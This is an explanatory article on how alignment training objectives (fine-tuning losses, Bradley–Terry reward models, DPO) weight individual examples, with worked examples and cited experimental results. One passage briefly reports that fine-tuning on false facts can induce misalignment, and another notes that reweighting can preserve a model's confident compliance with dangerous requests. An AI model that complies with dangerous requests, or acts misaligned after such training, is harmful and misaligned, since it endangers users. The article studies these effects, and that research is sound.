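# Reading alignment objectives through per-example gradient weighting

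## How does an objective decide which examples matter?

Per-example gradient weighting is a way of analysing how a machine-learning model learns from its training data. A training objective is a formula that scores the model's output on each example, and training adjusts the model to improve those scores. The formula also implies an example weight, which multiplies each example's effect on the model and changes as the model's output on that example changes. An answer that the model already gives with near certainty may have almost no effect, while one to which it assigns a very low probability may have its full effect. Alignment objectives, which developers use to make language models follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests, differ a good deal in how they set this weight. Anyone who has the formula can work out the weight before training starts.

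### The objectives in brief

A language model uses billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, to compute probabilities for the next token (a word or a piece of one) from the text so far. A procedure called gradient descent sets these parameters. The training software takes a batch of examples and computes a loss, which is high when the outputs are bad. It then computes the gradient, which is how fast the loss would change with a small increase in each parameter. It moves all the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then takes the next batch. A batch's gradient is the average of its examples' gradients, so an example with a larger gradient counts for more in the step.

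In supervised fine-tuning, the examples are prompts paired with good answers. The loss is cross-entropy, the negative log of the probability the model assigns to each token of the answer. Each token has its own probability and so its own weight.

People often find it easier to compare two answers than to write a good one. A preference pair records such a comparison as a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response. A reward model is a network that learns from these pairs to output one number, the reward r, for any response. Its usual loss is based on the Bradley–Terry model, in which a person prefers response A to response B with probability σ(r_A − r_B). The logistic function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The margin m is the chosen response's reward minus the rejected one's, and the loss is −log σ(m), called the logistic loss.

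In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm raises the probability of answers that scored well. A penalty of strength β discourages the language model from drifting away from the reference model, a frozen copy of the starting model. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) found a way to train without a separate reward model. The best solution to the RLHF problem fixes a relation between rewards and probabilities, so the language model can supply the reward itself. This implicit reward is β times the logarithm of the current model's probability of a response divided by the reference model's. Direct preference optimization (DPO) applies the logistic loss to the margin between the implicit rewards of the preferred and rejected responses, and the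 language model doesn't have to generate any text during training.

### A weight times a direction

All the losses above see the model through a single number per example or per token. Call it the score, s. For a preference pair it is the margin; for a token it is a quantity that rises with the token's probability. The loss is a function of s, s is a function of the parameters θ, and the chain rule of calculus splits the gradient in two:

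∇L = L′(s) × ∇s

The second factor, ∇s, has one entry per parameter and gives the direction to move the parameters to raise the score. It depends on the network and the example's text, not on the choice of loss. The first factor, L′(s), is a single number. It is negative here because the loss falls as the score rises, and its size, w = −L′(s), is the example weight. A gradient step on the example therefore moves the parameters by the learning rate times w times ∇s.

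The derivative of the logistic loss −log σ(m) with respect to the margin m is −(1 − σ(m)), which equals −σ(−m). The weight is therefore σ(−m), the probability the reward model assigns to the wrong ordering of the pair. DPO uses the same weight, with its implicit margin as m, and a gradient step raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. The constant factor β scales every pair's gradient equally. Rafailov and colleagues also tried a version without the weight and report that it can cause the language model to degenerate.

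Reinforcement learning fits the same form, at least when written over pairs of answers. *Reward-Weighted Preference Optimization for Selective Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (2026) compares the reinforcement-learning and preference updates and shows that they share a direction, the difference between the gradients of the two answers' log-probabilities, and differ only in its multiplier. The reinforcement-learning multiplier is the gap in reward between the two answers, regardless of how the model currently ranks them, while the preference multiplier shrinks as the model comes to rank them correctly. The paper also proves that the distance between the two updates is at most a constant times the average difference between the multipliers.

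### Weight, gradient norm and effect on behaviour

An example's weight, its effect on the model, and its effect on the behaviour we care about are easy to confuse, but they are separate quantities, and a large value of one does not imply a large value of another.

The example weight is w. The gradient norm is w times the length of ∇s, so it also reflects how strongly the parameters affect that particular score. In a reward model, the length of ∇s depends on how far apart the two responses lie in the network's internal representation. The effect on behaviour is the change in the model's output on some other input after a step on this example. To first order, the score of another input C changes by the learning rate times w times the dot product of ∇s and ∇s_C, so it doesn't change if the two gradients are at right angles, whatever the weight.

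An example's weight, its gradient norm and its effect on a test input can rank examples differently. Suppose a model has two parameters and its score s is the sum of an input's two features, each multiplied by one parameter, so that ∇s is the input itself. Example A is the input (1, 0) with weight 0.9, and example B is (0, 5) with weight 0.3. A has three times the weight, but B has the larger gradient norm, 1.5 against 0.9. For a test input C = (2, 0), a step on A raises C's score by 1.8 times the learning rate, and a step on B leaves it unchanged.

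Researchers who prune datasets have run into the first of these gaps. *Deep Learning on a Data Diet* (2021) proposed two scores for finding important training images. GraNd is the gradient norm, and EL2N is the distance between the model's predicted probabilities and the correct label, so it is closely related to the example weight. On both scores, high-scoring images tended to be blurry or taken from strange angles, while low-scoring images were typical views of their class. But a replication, *Does "Deep Learning on a Data Diet" reproduce?* (2023), could not reproduce the result for GraNd at initialisation, and found that the score at that point correlates with the input's norm. The toy model has the same flaw, since B's gradient norm is large because its features are large.

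Influence methods estimate how a training example affects a model's behaviour. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) presents TracIn, which tracks the loss on a test input during training and attributes each change to the training example used at that step. The practical version sums dot products between the training example's gradient and the test input's gradient at saved checkpoints. According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a training step lowers the loss on the test input when the dot product is positive and raises it when the dot product is negative, though using only a few checkpoints can reduce accuracy.

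*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a study of models that refuse harmless requests, splits the same quantity more finely. It treats the change in the prediction for one prompt after training on another as a product of three terms: the error on the trained example, the similarity of the two prompts in the model's gradients, and a term for the current prediction on the affected prompt. In the thesis *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), the similarity term stayed fairly stable during training on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, while the error term kept changing. This is some reason to watch the weights, since they are part of the error term. However, according to the thesis, applying the framework to language models is not straightforward.

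### Four weight profiles

A weight profile plots an example's weight against p, the model's probability for the labelled answer. In *Derivative Manipulation for General Example Weighting*, Wang, Hua and colleagues (2019) derived the profiles of four common losses for image classifiers. They took each loss's derivatives with respect to the logits, the raw class scores that softmax turns into probabilities, and added up the absolute values. For cross-entropy, the labelled class contributes 1 − p and the other classes together contribute another 1 − p, so the weight is 2(1 − p). The derivatives of all four losses point in the same direction and differ only by a multiplier. Generalised cross-entropy has a parameter, q, that takes it from cross-entropy at q = 0 to absolute error at q = 1. The values below use q = ½.

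| Loss | Example weight | Peaks at | Weight at p = 0.01 | at p = 0.5 | at p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 2(1−p) | p = 0 | 1.98 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| Absolute error | 2p(1−p) | p = ½ | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| Squared error | 4p(1−p)² | p = ⅓ | 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.0004 |
| Generalised cross-entropy | 2p^q(1−p) | p = q/(q+1) | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.02 |

All four objectives give almost no weight to an example the model has already learned. They differ on confident errors, which are examples where the model gives the labelled answer almost no probability. Cross-entropy gives these examples its maximum weight, and absolute error gives them a hundredth of that.

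Where to take the derivative is debatable. Zhang and Sabuncu (2018), in *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels*, introduced the generalised loss after finding that absolute error can do badly on challenging datasets. They took derivatives with respect to the probability, where the slope of absolute error is the same for every example, and concluded that it treats all examples equally. At the logits, the softmax adds a factor of p(1−p), so the examples are no longer equal. The choice therefore affects how two examples compare under one loss, but not how two losses compare on one example, since cross-entropy outweighs absolute error by 1/p at either point. The logits are the better choice because everything before them is common to all four losses.

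### What happens when a profile ignores confident errors

When a model is confidently wrong on an example, that example may be the one it most needs to learn, or the label may be wrong. The weighting profile cannot distinguish the two cases, and the 2019 experiments show the drawbacks of giving such examples either high or low weight.

Wang and colleagues trained a ResNet-44, a standard image network at the time, on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes and 500 training images per class. With clean labels, training with cross-entropy reached 70.0 percent test accuracy, while training with absolute error reached 8.2 percent. They then gave each training image a 40 percent chance of having its label replaced with a wrong one, drawn uniformly from the other classes. Cross-entropy fell to 53.2 percent, while the best of their redesigned profiles, which peaks at p = ⅓, reached 61.0 percent. With clean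 labels, the same profile reached 69.3 percent, close to cross-entropy. All runs used one fixed random seed, and generalised cross-entropy, the older compromise, reached 58.6 percent with the noisy labels, so the improvement over it is modest. The improvement of nearly eight points over cross-entropy is less likely to be due to chance.

In *IMAE for Noise-Robust Learning*, Wang, Hua and colleagues (2019) mislabelled 40 percent of the ten-class CIFAR-10 dataset and measured how many of the clean images and false labels the network fitted. When trained with cross-entropy, it fitted 96.2 percent of the clean images but also 75.0 percent of the false labels. With absolute error, it fitted only 8.1 percent of the false labels, but also fewer of the clean images, at 74.3 percent.

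The position of the peak cannot fully explain why absolute error fails outright on 100 clean classes, because squared error also peaks at ⅓ and reached only 28.0 percent on the clean labels. In *A Curriculum View of Robust Loss Functions*, Ou and Zhang (2023) traced the failure to the first steps of training. An untrained network spreads its probability over all the classes, so the labelled class starts with very little. Their approximation for the starting score implies a p of about 0.07 with ten classes and about 0.006 with 100. Since cross-entropy gives an example 1/p times as much weight as absolute error does, absolute error's starting weight is about 14 times smaller with ten classes and about 160 times smaller with 100. With 100 classes, p barely changes before the learning rate decays.

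The measured accuracies are consistent with this. On clean CIFAR-10, training with absolute error gave 91.93 percent accuracy, close to the 92.96 percent from cross-entropy. On clean CIFAR-100 it gave only 9.85 percent, against 71.02 percent for cross-entropy, and its accuracy on the training images was hardly better. Ou and Zhang then changed only the profile, stretching it sideways so that untrained examples began with a useful weight. In those runs, clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose from 3.69 to 70.97 percent. This is strong, direct evidence that the profile, rather than some other property of the loss, caused the low accuracy.

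A weighting profile that ignores confident errors resists bad labels, but at the start of training nearly every example can look like a confident error, so the model may never start learning. Bondugula, Mazuelas and colleagues (2026) note in *Minimax Generalized Cross-Entropy* that generalised cross-entropy is still prone to underfitting on complex datasets. Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère (2026) point to an alternative in *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks*. A loss can keep the weight of correctly classified examples high instead of shrinking the weight of misclassified ones. Either change lowers the share of the total weight that goes to suspect labels.

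The same problem arises for each token when training language models. In *Beyond Log Likelihood*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models with the family of weights p^α(1−p), in which α near 0 gives cross-entropy and α = 1 gives absolute error. On mathematics, where Qwen2.5-Math-7B already gave the training tokens an average probability of 0.81, the model averaged 36.5 percent across five benchmarks after absolute error training and 22.7 percent after cross-entropy training. On puzzles made of letters drawn in keyboard characters, where the average probability was about 0.01, a related model solved 35.2 percent after cross-entropy training and none after absolute error training. On medical questions, where the average was near 0.5, the choice made little difference. Training can ignore a pretrained model's confident errors in a subject the model already knows, but in a new subject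 those errors are most of what it has to learn.

### Four preference pairs

For a preference pair with margin m, the logistic weight σ(−m) equals 1 − p, where p is the probability that a reward model assigns to the labelled ordering. This is the cross-entropy profile without the factor of 2.

| Pair | Margin | Loss | Example weight | Weight share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Already learned | +4 | 0.02 | 0.018 | 1% |
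| Undecided | 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 21% |
| Wrong | −2 | 2.13 | 0.88 | 37% |
| Confidently wrong | −6 | 6.00 | 0.998 | 42% |

The weight share is a pair's weight divided by the total for the four pairs; rounding makes the column add up to 101. Between the last two rows, the loss nearly triples but the weight rises by only 13 percent, because the logistic weight cannot exceed 1. The confident error accounts for 68 percent of the total loss but 42 percent of the total weight. Anyone who ranks examples by loss will therefore overstate how much the worst ones affect training.

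An example's share of the total weight also depends on the other examples. One pair with a margin of +4 has negligible weight, but about 55 of them together weigh as much as the pair at −6. In a long training run, most pairs may end up with positive margins, and their weights shrink as those margins grow.

Object detection faced this crowding problem long before language-model alignment did. A detector checks thousands of regions in an image, nearly all of them empty background. Hard-example mining trains only on the cases that the current detector gets wrong. *Training Region-based Object Detectors with Online Hard Example Mining* (Shrivastava, Gupta and Girshick, 2016) traces the method back to face detectors of the mid-1990s. Its own version sorts about 4,000 regions by loss, removes near-duplicates and keeps the 128 with the highest loss, so every other region gets a weight of zero. *Focal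 Loss for Dense Object Detection* (Lin, Goyal and colleagues, 2017) reduces the weights smoothly instead. It multiplies cross-entropy by (1−p)^γ, so with γ = 2 an example at p = 0.9 has a hundredth of its former loss. Lin and colleagues describe this as the opposite of a robust loss, because it reduces the loss on easy examples rather than hard ones. This suits a dataset whose labels are mostly right.

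A margin of 0 means that the model is undecided between the two responses, but people may still clearly prefer one. Wang and colleagues also define "uncertain examples" relative to the model, as those with p near one half. DPO training normally starts from the reference model, so every implicit reward, and therefore every margin, is zero at the first step. A pair that sets a correct answer against gibberish then has a weight of 0.5, the same as a pair on which annotators would disagree. An ambiguous pair, whose two responses are close in quality, can have a margin of −6 if the model has come to strongly favour the response that this particular annotator rejected. The logistic loss then gives it a weight of 0.998.

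## Why do confident errors dominate supervised fine-tuning?

Supervised fine-tuning on a 500-token answer amounts to 500 classification problems, with every token in the vocabulary as a possible class. At each position, the correct class is the training answer's token (the target), to which the model assigns probability p. The derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to token i's logit is p_i − 1 if i is the target and p_i otherwise. A gradient step therefore raises the target's logit in proportion to 1 − p and lowers every other logit in proportion to that token's probability. For language models it is simpler to drop the factor of 2 used for image classifiers and call 1 − p the weight.

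This weight cannot exceed 1, so confident errors dominate only when most other tokens have small weights. The average weight over a dataset is one minus the average target probability, which is 0.19 for the mathematics data in Li et al.'s *Beyond Log Likelihood*. A target with almost no probability therefore counts about five times as much as the average token in that data. If such targets made up 5 percent of the data, they would have 26 percent of the total weight. In the paper's data on unfamiliar puzzles, nearly every token has a weight close to 1, so no group dominates.

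Li and colleagues traced most of the damage from cross-entropy in a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model to the 10% of tokens with the lowest initial probabilities. Training on only the most probable 10% gave better results than training on all tokens.

### Unsure, or sure of something else

A model may give a target low probability for two reasons, according to *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026). The model may be uncertain, in which case the training answer may supply new information, or it may confidently prefer a coherent alternative, in which case the training answer may be noise. Entropy, −Σ p_i ln p_i, distinguishes these cases. It is zero when one token has all the probability and highest when all tokens are equally likely.

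Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens and the training text reads "The capital of Australia is Canberra". The table gives the weight on "Canberra" under cross-entropy and under two alternatives described below. The values in the entropy column are divided by ln 3, the maximum entropy for three tokens.

| State of the model | Canberra | Sydney | Melbourne | Entropy | Cross-entropy weight | Entropy-adaptive weight | Dynamic Fine-Tuning weight |
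|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.09 |
| Sure of Sydney | 0.10 | 0.89 | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.31 | 0.09 |
| Already learned | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.002 | 0.02 |

Cross-entropy gives "Canberra" the same weight whether the model is undecided between Sydney and Melbourne or confident in Sydney. The update lowers the Sydney and Melbourne logits equally in the unsure case, and lowers almost only Sydney's in the confident case. Across all three logits, the gradient has length 1.10 in the unsure case and 1.27 in the confident one. For a given p, this length varies by at most a factor of √2, whatever the vocabulary size.

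### Confident conflicts and forgetting

Fine-tuning a model on one subject often makes it worse at others, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Reinforcement learning on the model's own answers tends to do less of this damage. To find out why, Diao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning*, plotted token probability against entropy for ordinary fine-tuning data and for on-policy data, meaning answers sampled from the model itself. Tokens in the sampled answers had either high probability or high entropy. The fine-tuning data also contained a cluster of tokens with low probability and low entropy, which they named confident conflicts. Many were specific names, rare technical terms or noise. In their example, the model expects "ball" where the text has "truncated icosahedron".

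Some of this gap follows from how sampling works, because a model that puts nearly all its probability on one token rarely samples another. The plot shows what outside data adds, but not that the addition does harm. *Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) gives more direct evidence. Fine-tuning Qwen3-4B on the original answers in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, cut its accuracy from 92.5 to 83.09 percent. Fine-tuning it instead on correct answers it had written itself raised its accuracy to 94.62 percent. The two sets of answers also differ in style and detail, so confident conflicts may not explain the whole difference.

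Diao and colleagues ran a pilot that isolates confident errors better. They removed the loss on tokens in the bottom 15 percent for both probability and entropy, and report that this nearly eliminated forgetting on their benchmarks. They argue that confident conflicts produce very large gradients while uncertain tokens produce gentler ones. At the logits, this difference can explain at most a small part of the result, because an unlikely target has a weight near 1 whether the model is confident or uncertain. I think the harm more likely comes from pushing down a single well-established prediction, though the pilot doesn't test this.

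The proposed method replaces the mask with a multiplier H, which is the entropy over the 20 most likely tokens divided by ln 20 so that it lies between 0 and 1. Multiplying the token's loss by H changes its gradient weight to H(1 − p). In the Canberra example, the unsure model keeps most of its weight, while the model that is sure of Sydney loses about two-thirds.

The main experiment used three models fine-tuned on 19,000 correct mathematics answers written by a much larger model. The mathematics score averages GSM8K and two years of AIME, a hard school competition. The general score averages tests of knowledge, instruction following and Chinese pronoun resolution. All figures are means of three runs.

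| Model | Score | Before | Cross-entropy | Entropy-adaptive | Dynamic Fine-Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Mathematics | 68.3 | 69.4 | 69.3 | 63.5 |
| | General | 81.1 | 76.5 | 80.1 | 78.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Mathematics | 43.8 | 66.5 | 65.5 | 55.3 |
| | General | 84.8 | 81.6 | 83.7 | 80.7 |
| GLM4-9B | Mathematics | 34.5 | 40.1 | 39.4 | 36.4 |
| | General | 76.6 | 70.6 | 72.7 | 68.2 |

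The 32-billion-parameter model is the best test of whether entropy weighting slows learning, because it had the most to learn. Entropy weighting kept nearly all of its improvement in mathematics and cut the loss in general performance from 3.2 points to 1.1. The smallest model gained only about a point in mathematics from cross-entropy, so its results are weak evidence on this question. Each AIME has 30 problems, so one-point differences in these averages mean little.

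In medicine, the method matched cross-entropy on the medical tests and reduced the drop in general performance from 4.8 points to 1.6. On tool use, it reduced the drop from 6.3 points to 3.6, but the model gained only 0.3 points on the task, compared with 0.9 under cross-entropy.

Diao and colleagues also tried discarding the 15 percent of tokens with the lowest entropy. The mathematics score fell to 65.6, below its level before fine-tuning. They concluded that confident conflicts carry information the model needs. But this mask also discards low-entropy tokens that the model already predicts correctly, so the experiment doesn't show which group's removal lowered the score.

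### Dynamic Fine-Tuning

Dynamic Fine-Tuning came a few months earlier and uses only the target's probability. *On the Generalization of SFT* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) derives it by rewriting supervised fine-tuning as reinforcement learning, in which the model samples an answer and receives a reward only if it matches the training answer. If the model gives the training answer probability π, the reward must be 1/π for the average update to equal the supervised one. A training answer with probability 0.01 thus carries an implicit reward of 100. Wu and colleagues attribute unstable training and poor generalisation to this inverse factor, and cancel it by multiplying the loss by the target's probability.

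They do this token by token. The loss is −p̄ log p, where p̄ equals p but counts as a constant when the software takes the derivative. Cross-entropy contributes a weight of 1 − p, so the new weight is:

w = p(1 − p)

This is the absolute-error profile without the factor of 2, and it gives the same update as the α = 1 objective in *Beyond Log Likelihood*. In the Canberra example, the weight drops to 0.09 in both low-probability cases, so the method cannot distinguish an unsure model from one that is sure of Sydney.

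The model's 1-in-100 chance of sampling that answer cancels the implicit reward of 100, and the weight at each token's logit stays below 1. The derivation motivates the method but doesn't prove that the inverse factor causes poor generalisation.

Even so, the initial gains were large. After training with the weighted loss on 100,000 mathematics examples, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 37.15 percent across five benchmarks, compared with 23.62 percent with cross-entropy and 21.25 percent before training. On the HumanEval programming test, the weighted loss raised Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's score from 62.2 to 67.7 percent, while cross-entropy lowered it to 54.9 percent. The gain depends on weighting each token separately. When Wu and colleagues instead multiplied the loss by the probability of the whole answer, a 1.5-billion-parameter model barely changed, because that probability is a product of many numbers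 below 1 and the weights were therefore very small.

### What later tests found

*PriFT* (Wang, Salzmann and colleagues, 2026) tested Dynamic Fine-Tuning and entropy weighting on the same 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. Dynamic Fine-Tuning averaged 35.89 percent, entropy weighting 23.06 percent and cross-entropy 23.54 percent. This agrees with both original papers, since Diao and colleagues aimed to match cross-entropy on the target task rather than beat it. On programming, all three methods lowered Qwen3-4B-Instruct's score from 51.83 percent to between 42 and 45 percent.

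Li, He and colleagues tested the general abilities of three models after training them on mathematics. Entropy weighting scored between 0.2 and 1.0 points higher than cross-entropy on all three. But cross-entropy training also raised the models' general scores, so there was little forgetting to prevent. The evidence that entropy weighting reduces forgetting still comes mainly from the original experiments.

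Dynamic Fine-Tuning's advantage looks smaller when Wang, Salzmann and colleagues count the problems the model solved at least once in 16 attempts. This share fell from 64.12 percent before training to 55.52 percent with cross-entropy and 53.86 percent with Dynamic Fine-Tuning. They attribute the drop to a feedback loop in which likely tokens get more weight, which makes them even more likely, while unlikely tokens get less and less. In their medical data, the probabilities of the initially most likely fifth of tokens rose almost to one, and those of the least likely fifth fell towards zero.

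The remedy takes the multiplier from a frozen copy of the starting model, so the weight becomes p₀(1 − p), where p₀ never changes. With this change, the share of problems solved within 16 attempts rises to 68.62 percent. Because the two methods differ only in where the multiplier comes from, the improvement is good evidence for the feedback loop.

Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *InfoSFT*, found that Dynamic Fine-Tuning reduces the entropy of the model's outputs to nearly zero. Wu and colleagues evaluated their models by sampling answers, and a low-entropy model makes fewer random errors when sampled. When the model always chose its most likely token, cross-entropy scored higher than Dynamic Fine-Tuning on MATH500 for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model (61.6 against 59.2 percent) and for Llama-3.1-8B (24.0 against 15.5). Dynamic Fine-Tuning still scored 12 points higher on the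 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, so reduced randomness explains only part of its advantage.

### When the confident error is the thing to correct

In the Canberra example, the model is confident and the training text is right. Entropy measures how sure a model is, not whether it is correct, so entropy weighting protects "Sydney" just as it would protect a true belief from a bad label. It also protects harmful habits, because the opening words of a refusal are confident conflicts for a model that reliably complies with dangerous requests. Diao and colleagues advise against using the method to correct outdated facts and note that it can preserve the errors of a confidently wrong model.

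Suppose the vocabulary has two tokens, each small step moves the logits directly, and the target starts at a probability of 0.001. Compared with cross-entropy at the same learning rate, reaching 0.5 takes about 13 times as many steps with entropy weighting and about 130 times as many with Dynamic Fine-Tuning. Real networks share parameters between tokens, so these ratios are only a guide.

The experiments support this, at least for Dynamic Fine-Tuning. Wu and colleagues trained a model on Natural Questions, a set of factual queries from real users. Cross-entropy raised its score from 31.24 to 36.62 percent, while Dynamic Fine-Tuning, their own method, lowered it to 30.14. Sabbaghi and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on worked solutions in an unfamiliar format, which sets the reasoning apart with special markers. Two epochs (passes through the data) with cross-entropy raised accuracy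 on AMC competition problems from 43.7 to 52.4 percent. Dynamic Fine-Tuning cut it to 38.1, and the model never learned the format. Li and colleagues found that cross-entropy also did better in languages with little training data. These experiments tested facts, formats and languages, so it is an inference that harmful habits would behave the same way, though the arithmetic of the weights gives no reason to expect otherwise.

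A full weight does not guarantee a correction either. *Why Supervised Fine-Tuning Fails to Learn* (2026) finds that when the base model strongly prefers a wrong answer, the error tends to persist through fine-tuning. The cap on the weight may be part of the reason, because a stronger preference for the wrong answer needs a larger correction but gets hardly any more weight. The paper's remedy is to continue pretraining on relevant text before fine-tuning.

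Overriding a confident belief can have side effects beyond forgetting. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on false facts can induce misalignment. One of its experiments trained the model to give false outcomes for 12 news events whose true outcomes it already strongly favoured. The paper points out that the model cannot distinguish a true update that contradicts its knowledge from a falsehood. A weight computed only from the model's probabilities cannot separate them either.

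Changing the weights partway through training can reduce the conflict. Sabbaghi and colleagues propose weights that peak at intermediate probabilities and fall to zero at both extremes. Using these weights from the start also failed to teach the new reasoning format. They then trained for one epoch with cross-entropy, which made the format likely, and switched to their own weights for a second epoch. This model solved 50 percent of the 2024 AIME problems within eight attempts, compared with 43.3 percent after two epochs of cross-entropy, a difference of two problems. Cross-entropy alone still did better on AMC.

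## Which comparisons shape a reward model most?

A reward model has no written answer to imitate. It learns from preference pairs, and each pair's weight depends on how far apart the model currently scores the two responses. Under the Bradley–Terry loss, a pair with margin m has the weight 1 − σ(m), one minus the model's predicted probability of the labelled preference. The margin is r_c − r_r, the chosen response's reward minus the rejected one's, so the gradient over all the model's parameters is:

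∇L = −(1 − σ(m)) × (∇r_c − ∇r_r)

A gradient step therefore raises the chosen reward relative to the rejected one.

### The weight does not peak at ties

This loss gives the most weight to pairs that the model confidently ranks in the wrong order, with weights rising from 0.5 at a tie towards 1. People sometimes say that it concentrates on pairs with similar scores, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) makes this claim alongside the correct gradient, but the claim holds only among pairs that the model already ranks correctly. In *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals* (2026), Lin, Wei and colleagues trained plain Bradley–Terry models on about 100,000 pairs. These models ranked roughly 75 percent of unseen pairs correctly, so the other quarter had weights of at least one half.

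The confusion may come from the related problem of choosing which pairs to send to raters. Suppose the model gives one order probability p, and p is accurate. The label agrees with that order with probability p, which gives the pair a weight of 1 − p, and disagrees with probability 1 − p, which gives it a weight of p. The expected weight is therefore 2p(1 − p), which is highest when p = 1/2. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) chooses pairs by their Fisher information, a measure of how much information a label should provide about the parameters. For a Bradley–Terry model, Fisher information also contains the factor p(1 − p). A pair the model is undecided about can therefore be the best one to label, even though a pair it confidently gets wrong has more weight once labeled.

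### Why similar responses get weak updates

The weight is only one part of the gradient norm. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When Distance Distracts*, worked out the other part for the usual kind of reward model, which is a language model with a linear layer on top. The language model turns a prompt and response into a vector h, its final hidden state, also called the representation. The linear layer, or head, computes the reward as v·h + b, where v is a learned vector and b a learned constant. The constant cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other:

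m = v·(h_c − h_r)

The derivative of the margin m with respect to v is h_c − h_r, so the norm of the head's gradient is (1 − σ(m)) × d, where d is the distance between the two representations.

For the rest of the network, Xie and colleagues derive only an upper bound. They assume that similar representations respond similarly to small parameter changes, and that a constant L limits how fast the response can vary with distance. The full gradient norm is then at most (1 − σ(m)) × k × d, where k = √(1 + (L‖v‖)²). The assumption could fail if the network computed two similar representations in very different ways. In practice, the correlation between distance and the full sensitivity was 0.93 for gemma-2b-it, a small Google model. For Meta's Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, it was 0.68 at the start and 0.93 after some training.

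In a hypothetical example, a reward model misranks two pairs by the same margin. The first pair compares a refusal of a dangerous request with an answer to it, and the second compares working code with a copy that has one wrong variable. The distances are 10 for the first pair and 1 for the second, v has length 1, and training updates only the head, at a learning rate of 0.01.

| Pair | Margin | Example weight | Distance | Head's gradient norm | Change in margin after one step |
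|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal or compliance | −1 | 0.73 | 10 | 7.3 | +0.73 |
| Working or broken code | −1 | 0.73 | 1 | 0.73 | +0.007 |

The gradient norms differ by a factor of 10, but the corrections differ by a factor of 100, because the change in margin is proportional to the squared distance. The distance also limits how badly the model can misrank a pair, since the magnitude of the margin can't exceed the length of v times the distance. The code pair is already at that limit, so its weight can't exceed 0.73. Only pairs with distant representations can be misranked with extreme confidence, and those pairs also have larger gradients for a given weight.

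Xie and colleagues found the same pattern in RewardBench, a benchmark that tests whether reward models choose the better of two responses. Among pairs with nearly equal prediction error, the gradient norm rose with distance. The benchmark's Reasoning category, which includes many pairs of nearly identical programs, had the smallest distances and the smallest average gradient norm.

### Dividing by the distance

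Their remedy, NormBT, multiplies each pair's loss by μ/d, where μ is a running average of the distances in recent batches, and treats this multiplier as a constant when computing the gradient. If μ is 5 in the example above, the refusal pair's multiplier is 0.5 and the code pair's is 5, so both head gradients have a norm of 3.7. The refusal pair's margin still moves ten times as far, because making the margins move equally would require dividing by the squared distance.

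The main experiment trained both base models on each of two datasets of 80,000 pairs. The Unified-Feedback pairs are a random sample from a large mix of public collections, and Skywork is a curated set. The table gives the change in RewardBench accuracy, in percentage points, relative to the ordinary loss.

| Base model | Training data | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
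| gemma-2b-it | Unified-Feedback | +0.6 | −0.6 | 0.0 | +5.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Unified-Feedback | +1.4 | −0.1 | +2.5 | +5.2 |
| gemma-2b-it | Skywork | +2.5 | +0.1 | +0.1 | +3.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Skywork | −2.2 | +0.4 | −1.1 | +7.6 |

Reasoning improved in all four settings. Llama on Skywork scored lower in Chat and Safety, as one would expect when distant pairs get less weight, but the other settings mostly didn't show these losses. With five random seeds per method and half the Unified-Feedback data, Reasoning improved by 5.2 ± 2.1 points and Safety hardly changed. Among RewardBench pairs on which the two gemma models disagreed, NormBT's advantage was largest when the distance was small, which supports the proposed mechanism.

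Other results suggest that distance is only part of the explanation. Gradient clipping, a standard technique that limits the size of each batch's gradient, raised gemma's Reasoning score from 75.4 to 78.0 without changing the balance between pairs in a batch. NormBT reached 80.7, so part of its gain may come from avoiding oversized steps. On RM-Bench, a harder test of subtle differences, the overall score rose from 57.9 to 59.0, but the score on code didn't improve.

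Lin and colleagues reimplemented NormBT on a smaller model, DeBERTa-v3-base, and found almost no difference in accuracy, which averaged 74.6 percent over three seeds with either loss. Their test pairs came from general preference datasets, so an improvement confined to reasoning might not show up in the average. Still, the result gives little reason to expect NormBT to help on every kind of comparison.

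### What happens when raters disagree

An ordinary preference label gives one response as better, even if the raters were almost evenly split. A soft label keeps the split as a target probability t. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) describes two ways to estimate it, from several raters' votes or from an AI system's scores. The loss becomes:

−t log σ(m) − (1 − t) log(1 − σ(m))

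The loss's slope with respect to the margin m is σ(m) − t, so the signed weight is t − σ(m). The weight is zero when the model's predicted probability σ(m) equals the target t, which happens at m = ln(t/(1 − t)).

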